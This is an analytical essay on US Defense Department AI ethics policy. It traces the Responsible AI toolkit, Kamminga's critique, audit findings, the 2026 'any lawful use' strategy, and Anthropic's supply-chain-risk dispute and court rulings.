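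Some questions in the toolkit are "gates", which a team should deal with before it moves to the next stage. If the team treats the 95% target as a gate, it has to fix the software before moving on. However, each project defines its own thresholds because the right figure depends on the use, so a manager under pressure could lower the target to 90% and proceed. The first version had no tool for deciding who sets a gate and who is accountable for passing it, though its developers promised to add one.

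The example also covers only part of the "governable" principle. Flagging unfamiliar images helps the team "detect and avoid unintended consequences", but someone still has to decide who can switch the software off, and when.

The team could also have skipped the exercise, because the toolkit is voluntary and has no legal or policy authority of its own. Yet the CDAO stated in *Responsible AI* that it does not develop or deploy AI unless it is "aligned with DoD's AI Ethical Principles". A rule can be binding even if the method for following it is optional, but officials then need another way to check that projects comply.

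The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 requires weapons projects under review to show that they have plans to stay consistent with the principles and the Pathway. A team can use its answers from the toolkit as evidence. Software that only labels drone footage is not a weapon, so it would probably escape this review even if commanders later used its labels to choose targets.

### Kamminga's bicycle brake

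War on the Rocks published its most direct criticism of the programme before the toolkit existed. *More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile* (Kamminga, 2022) takes its title from the sociologist Ulrich Beck. Jorrit Kamminga directed the ethics division of RAIN, a research firm that specialises in AI and defence. He complained that ethics had as little effect on military AI as a bicycle brake would have on a hypersonic missile.

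Kamminga argued that the United States and its allies reward speed because they fear that China or another rival will overtake them. He said they copy Silicon Valley's habits of building prototypes quickly and updating software constantly. He pointed out that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, made the Chinese threat its main theme and did not recommend getting ethical checks in order before deploying more AI.

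Kamminga then argued that the principles had no comparable force behind them. Nobody had the authority to enforce them, and he saw no political or bureaucratic will to turn them into law. If leaders push for speed and nobody can insist on care, speed will take priority whenever the two conflict. He concluded that ethics would remain a by-product of military competition until governments valued it for its own sake.

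The conclusion depends on how often speed and care conflict. Kamminga treated the tension as structural, but he described no system that the Pentagon had rushed into use at the expense of its principles. His best evidence was governments' own statements of their aims. In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised an approach that "will enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. He thought such language weakened ethical rules from the start, since a rule that never constrains anyone has little purpose.

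Britain had published its own ethical principles that same month, in a policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. NATO had agreed on six principles in October 2021, according to the Lieber Institute's *Translating AI Ethical Principles into Practice*. Kamminga thought the American principles had influenced both, and he offered four readings of the common framework that was emerging:

- a stopgap until binding rules arrive
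- a substitute for such rules, under which militaries regulate themselves
- a reason to be strict with suppliers, who would have to show that their products are trustworthy and explainable
- an example for other countries, some of which may have to take ethics seriously because they depend on technology from countries that hold these principles

Later events best fit the idea that the principles set an example for other countries. In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and *The Pentagon's AI Ethics Push* reports that more than 50 countries had signed it by 2024. The signatures show that the language spread, but they are poor evidence of how the signatories' militaries behave. Kamminga asked what the moral high ground is worth "if Russian tanks are at your doorstep", and answered that ethics should express a country's values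 whatever its rivals do.

The interpretation about suppliers had less support in 2022. Kamminga doubted that the Pentagon could make explainability a legal requirement while researchers were still working out what explainable AI meant. He also thought explanations alone might never make a system ethical on a complicated battlefield.

His most useful point concerns self-regulation. He acknowledged that critics could dismiss the principles as "ethics-washing", a charge Lucy Suchman had made in the 2020 Fortune report. But he argued that because the Pentagon had committed itself publicly, it now had to report on its progress and answer for any gap between its words and its conduct. He is partly right, since anyone can compare a published principle with a published contract or test result. But if the Pentagon withholds the results, outsiders have only the principle. Even if they can prove a gap,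 the Pentagon faces few consequences unless Congress, a court or a supplier acts on it.

### Was there really no news of implementation?

Kamminga also wrote, incorrectly, that there had "so far not been public statements related to implementation". The Pentagon had publicised Hicks's memo the year before in *Memo Outlines DOD Plans for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. It had released the Pathway three months before his article, and outside experts assessed it within about a week in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon reaches important waypoint in long journey toward adopting 'responsible AI'*. Kamminga's next sentence also undercuts the claim by praising the Defense Innovation Unit's published guidelines as the best effort so far.

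The mistake matters because he used the supposed silence to question whether the Pentagon wanted to follow its own principles. By September 2022 it had a plan, a list of tasks and officials responsible for them. A narrower claim would have been easier to defend, because the memo and the Pathway set out what the Pentagon intended to do but could not show that any system had become safer or fairer. Earlier that year RSIS (2022), the commentary series of a Singapore school of international studies, had likewise described the application of Responsible AI as "still at a nascent stage".

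His point about enforcement holds up better, although the revision of Directive 3000.09 makes weapons an exception. For other military AI, the Pentagon produced a voluntary toolkit and worksheets that bound only some suppliers. His charge that the work was inward-looking has held up less well, because the CDAO put the toolkit online publicly, citing transparency as its reason in the *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023).

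### What auditors found

GAO's auditors had access inside the Pentagon that Kamminga lacked. In June 2023 GAO reported that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and that none of the services had its own. An Army official told the auditors that commands could buy AI as they saw fit. Officials had been working on guidance but paused when the CDAO was set up, and they could not say when they would finish. GAO warned that AI purchases could grow faster than the rules for them, a concern close to Kamminga's. As of May 2025, GAO considered its main recommendation only partly addressed.

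The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024) found similar delays when it examined how the CDAO was developing AI strategy and policy. A directive defining the CDAO's role was due on 1 June 2022 and was still a draft two years later. More than 60 official documents still gave duties to the four offices that had merged to form the CDAO, and the drafts dealt with only six of those documents. The CDAO and the Pentagon's chief information officer could not agree on what "digital infrastructure" meant, so each worried that the other's responsibilities overlapped with its own.

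The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2024, around the time the inspector general published these findings. Federal News Network called it a crucial step in defining the office's responsibilities. As of August 2025, the Pentagon had not published a further directive on how its different parts should work together on AI. GAO had recommended such guidance in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and it was the only one of that audit's seven recommendations still open. In June 2026, the Department of War Inspector General began checking on unfinished AI recommendations, including one from the 2024 evaluation (*Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations*, 2026).

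None of these audits counted how many of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort the Pentagon had completed. GAO closed six recommendations, but they concerned matters such as strategy, inventories and common terminology, so they don't show how much of the Pathway was finished. DefenseScoop reported that GAO found the Pentagon had defined AI job roles but had not assigned responsibility for the remaining steps needed to identify its AI workforce. The Pentagon did finish the toolkit called for in the Pathway, but the audits do not show how many projects used it or what those projects changed because of it.

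The audits also complicate Kamminga's explanation that ethics lagged mainly because of the race for speed. The Pentagon's rules for buying and adopting AI were late too, though they should have been finished first if speed were the main reason. Officials blamed the time it took to consult so many offices, a shortage of staff and the reorganisation. Ordinary bureaucratic delay therefore accounts for some of the lag that Kamminga attributed to military competition. Competition may better explain why the Pentagon kept buying AI before the guidance was ready.

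### The reply that trust speeds adoption

Pentagon leaders rejected the idea that they had to choose between speed and ethics. They argued that troops will not use a system they distrust, so earning their trust gets AI into service sooner. Hicks wanted AI adopted "not just rapidly, but also responsibly", as she put it in a 2024 speech that the U.S. Department of Defense reported. A former Pentagon official later made a similar case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, calling the supposed conflict "a false dichotomy".

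Contributors to War on the Rocks came to share part of this view. Plummer (2025) argued in *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* that this decision belongs to the people who fight. Another War on the Rocks article, about a later Pentagon memorandum, argued that operators adopt the AI they trust and refuse the rest.

Some evidence supports the reply. In its 2022 trial, the Defense Innovation Unit noticed that suppliers with a good grasp of Responsible AI tended to perform better overall, and it suggested that buyers treat a company's plan for Responsible AI as a sign of competence. But the trial involved only 11 suppliers, and the unit gave no figures for the relationship. Well-run companies may simply be good at both. The unit did not measure whether troops adopted the better-documented systems any faster.

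Even if the reply is right over several years, ethics and speed can still conflict on a particular deadline, because testing needs time and skilled people. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, wanted faster adoption of responsible AI but also warned that the government employed too few people with technical expertise. According to GAO, officials at the Joint AI Center had cautioned against rushing out early versions of AI for combat operations, because data, training and testing can take longer than for ordinary software.

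The reply also works better for some principles than others. Troops have good reason to demand reliable software that they can understand, but less reason to reject software whose errors harm other people. An operator might be satisfied with a system that finds every enemy vehicle but wrongly marks a few civilian ones, and the people in those civilian vehicles have no say in whether the Pentagon adopts it.

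## From ethical principles to "any lawful use" in the 2026 AI strategy

Since 2020 the Pentagon had used the term "Responsible AI" for its effort to put the five principles into practice. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined the term in an AI strategy memo issued on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he demanded that suppliers' models have no ideological "tuning" that makes answers less truthful, and that their usage policies not limit lawful military work.

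Hegseth repeated the change in a speech three days later. Tech Policy Press' *How to Think About the Anthropic Pentagon Dispute* quotes him as defining responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the Pentagon employs securely and within the law. "We will judge AI models on this standard alone," he added. Truthfulness and security overlap with the "reliable" principle, but his definition has no equivalent of auditable records or a way to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Defense Innovation Board had started from the law and added principles to it, most of which Hegseth's definition drops.

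### Orders and deadlines

The memo was one of three that the Pentagon issued that day to speed up its use of AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors. These of its orders bear most directly on the principles:

| Order | Who carries it out | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying AI | CDAO | 90 days (9 April 2026) |
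| Put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | 180 days (8 July 2026) |
| Arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release | CDAO | None given |
| Set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute | Under secretary for research and engineering | None given |
| Bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo | CDAO | None given |

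Hegseth wanted to eliminate "blockers", among which he listed testing and certification as well as data sharing, contracting and hiring. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In 2022 Kamminga had to infer from governments' stated aims that speed would take priority over care, which Hegseth later made an explicit instruction.

Hegseth's order on objectivity is harder to interpret because he did not define the term. Testers can measure how often a model answers factual questions correctly, but they have no comparable measure of ideological tuning. Suppose a supplier retrains an image classifier because it misidentifies one ethnic group more often than others. The "equitable" principle calls for this kind of correction, but a buyer who had read Hegseth's remarks about diversity and "social ideology" might reject the product because of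 it.

### Repeal, waiver and neglect

Hegseth's memo did not mention the 2020 adoption memo, the Pathway or Directive 3000.09, so it repealed none of them, but it made all three easier to set aside. The CDAO must align existing AI guidance with Hegseth's memo, which implies that the older text gives way wherever the two conflict. The Barrier Removal Board can also waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, including those in all three documents, which are policy. A waiver can exempt a single project and leave the published text unchanged, so outsiders might never learn of it.

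The board has no power over requirements that Congress writes into law. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate committee versions of the defence bill for fiscal year 2026 both told the Pentagon to develop frameworks for governing AI and create teams to assess models. Such provisions can require the Pentagon to assess models without setting the standard a model must meet.

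The principles can be neglected without being repealed or waived. The memo did not abolish the CDAO's Responsible AI staff, but it gave them no task of their own. Hegseth told the CDAO to track how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Usage and mission impact would be the main basis for future funding. He did not ask for any measure of errors, harm to civilians or compliance with the principles, so a manager who spent a month on the toolkit's questions would delay the project without having any additional results to report.

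The Pentagon had also reduced its capacity for independent testing. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, to about half its previous size, leaving 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He could not close the office by memo because Congress had created it in 1983.

### Well-defined uses and "any lawful use"

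The Pentagon can sign a contract with an "any lawful use" clause and still follow the "reliable" principle, which requires "well-defined uses", because the two rules bind different parties. The clause prevents a supplier from forbidding a lawful use, while the principle obliges the Pentagon to decide what a system is for and to test it for that purpose. Similarly, a hospital can buy a drug without any contractual limit on what its doctors treat, and still forbid them to prescribe it for conditions on which nobody has tested it.

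In practice the two conflict because the Pentagon is buying general-purpose models and wants everyone to use them. Hegseth planned to give leading commercial models to three million civilian and military staff through a platform called GenAI.mil, and nobody can list in advance everything they will ask the models to do.

The 30-day target adds to the difficulty. As an invented example, suppose an office relies on a model for 12 tasks, and one team needs five working days to test each of them. Testing all 12 would take that team 60 working days, but 30 calendar days contain only about 21. The team could test four tasks before the new version arrives, so the office would need three teams to test them all, and they would have to repeat the tests for each new version. Any office that updates its models quickly needs either more testers or fewer approved uses.

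The clause also weakens one source of warnings. A usage policy can reflect what a company's engineers know about where the model fails, as well as the company's values or its fear of bad publicity. Under the clause, a supplier can still warn that a model is unfit for a task, but the Pentagon is free to ignore the warning.

A use can also be lawful without complying with Pentagon policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review of autonomous weapons, but the deputy secretary can waive it, though not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. Skipping the senior review does not by itself make a weapon illegal. A supplier that wants the directive to limit how the Pentagon uses its model would need to have those limits written into the contract.

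### War on the Rocks on speed without assurance

In August 2026, War on the Rocks published a detailed criticism of the strategy, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Kane and Chaudhry did not object to faster adoption. They thought many of the old barriers should be removed and called their removal "necessary, but insufficient", but argued that the Pentagon had not built the capacity to evaluate the systems it could now deploy.

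In the 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, through the Maven Smart System, made by the data firm Palantir. It helped to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. Many people worked at once, so the average does not measure how long anyone spent on each target. But to exercise the "judgment and care" that the "responsible" principle demands, a commander would have to supervise the judgments made on all of them.

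Kane and Chaudhry then argued that older testing methods do not suit generative models. Earlier military AI did one task and stayed the same after deployment, so a single round of tests could cover it. Generative models do many tasks and change constantly. On one benchmark, leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. The benchmark dates from April 2025, so its figures do not describe current models, but the argument depends more on how widely reliability varies across tasks.

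They also warned that fluent answers with exact coordinates encourage operators to defer to the machine. This is a problem for Plummer's argument, in the same magazine, that the people who fight should decide which AI to trust. Their judgment is valuable only if they know when a model tends to fail, and a deployment within 30 days may not leave enough time to learn this.

The White House added to the pressure on 5 June with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. The memorandum made assurance, the work of showing that AI is reliable, controllable and lawful, one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry pointed out that it named no office to do this work and directed no money to it, but required new models to be deployed within about a month. They added that the Pentagon had missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects and had not explained the projects'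 status. The missed deadline suggests that removing rules was not enough to make the projects fast, though it does not show that better testing would have helped.

Other contributors wrote about law and strategy. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, looked for ways to improve legal reviews of weapons when battlefield technology changes quickly. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, treated moral legitimacy as a source of the Western alliance's strength that careless use of AI in targeting could squander. That gives commanders a practical reason to care about harm to foreign civilians.

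### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested the clause. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The government accepted Anthropic's usage restrictions at the time (University of Oxford, 2026).

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" during talks about GenAI.mil in autumn 2025. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. AEI's *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* dates the formal renegotiation to Hegseth's January memo. By the court's account, the Pentagon had already made the demand, and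 the memo extended it to every supplier.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each restriction. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. This resembles the Pentagon's own "reliable" principle, but applied by the supplier. He also argued that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This directly challenges the word "lawful", since a use can be legal simply because Congress has not yet considered it.

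Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the Pentagon. If the company refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

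Accounts give different dates for the designation because it came in stages. Hegseth announced it on 27 February. He made the formal determination on 3 March, according to the court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic received the notice on 4 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

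In February, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that Pentagon officials were pressing four AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations. According to BISI's *Pentagon AI Integration and Anthropic*, xAI had reportedly agreed at every level of classification, while OpenAI and Google were flexible about unclassified work and still negotiating over classified work. OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and others later agreed to "any lawful use". Kane and Chaudhry wrote that on 1 May the Pentagon expanded its list of leading AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

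Outsiders have had trouble checking the terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction that month and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and gone beyond the procurement law it relied on. She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic.

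Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had no back door into Claude on the Pentagon's systems and no technical means of enforcing its usage policy there. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also thought officials had not acted as if they really feared sabotage, because Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security only days before he called it a threat.

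The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under a broader 2018 law, upholding the designation on 25 September by two votes to one. In April it had refused to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war.

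Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the majority's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working, and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use models "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, noted that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion, not the open enforcement of contract terms.

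The majority's point about new versions also matters for the principles. If a supplier can change a model's behaviour with each release, tests of the previous version are weak evidence of how the new one will behave, and the 30-day target makes such changes more frequent. The Pentagon treated this as a reason to distrust one supplier, but it is also a reason to test every supplier's updates.

Neither court decided the case on the five principles. A win for Anthropic would not have obliged the Pentagon to buy Claude. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified AI work to other models.

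On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in late November, so only the designation under the 2018 law still stood going into December, as Lin had set aside the other.

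### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's case begins with democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but not the chief executive of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* argued that the government, including Congress, should set the terms on which the country fights. Amodei did not dispute that the Pentagon makes military decisions. He claimed only that a company may decline to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe.

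Another, more practical argument is that a commander needs to know that a system will work during an operation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model that shuts down unexpectedly. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, thought Lin had given this uncertainty too little weight. Officials also complained that Anthropic's two categories contained "considerable grey area". For example, a ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming drones is autonomous, but it may kill nobody. Negotiating each such case with a supplier would be slow, and could be dangerous in wartime.

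These arguments justify clear contract terms, and buying elsewhere if the parties cannot agree on them, but they are a weaker defence of the designation. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) observed that usage restrictions are extremely common and that a buyer who dislikes them can find another seller, as the Pentagon did when it signed with OpenAI. If a company risks such a designation for stating a limit, it also has less reason to be frank about what its model cannot do, which the Pentagon needs to know to define reliable uses.

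Supplier limits are still a poor substitute for public rules. A company can change its policy when its leaders or finances change, and the Pentagon can turn to a competitor with fewer scruples. Schneier and Sanders (2026) concluded in *Anthropic and the Pentagon* that if the public finds mass surveillance or autonomous warfare unacceptable, it needs new legal restrictions on them. Such a law would narrow what "any lawful use" permits for every supplier, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it.
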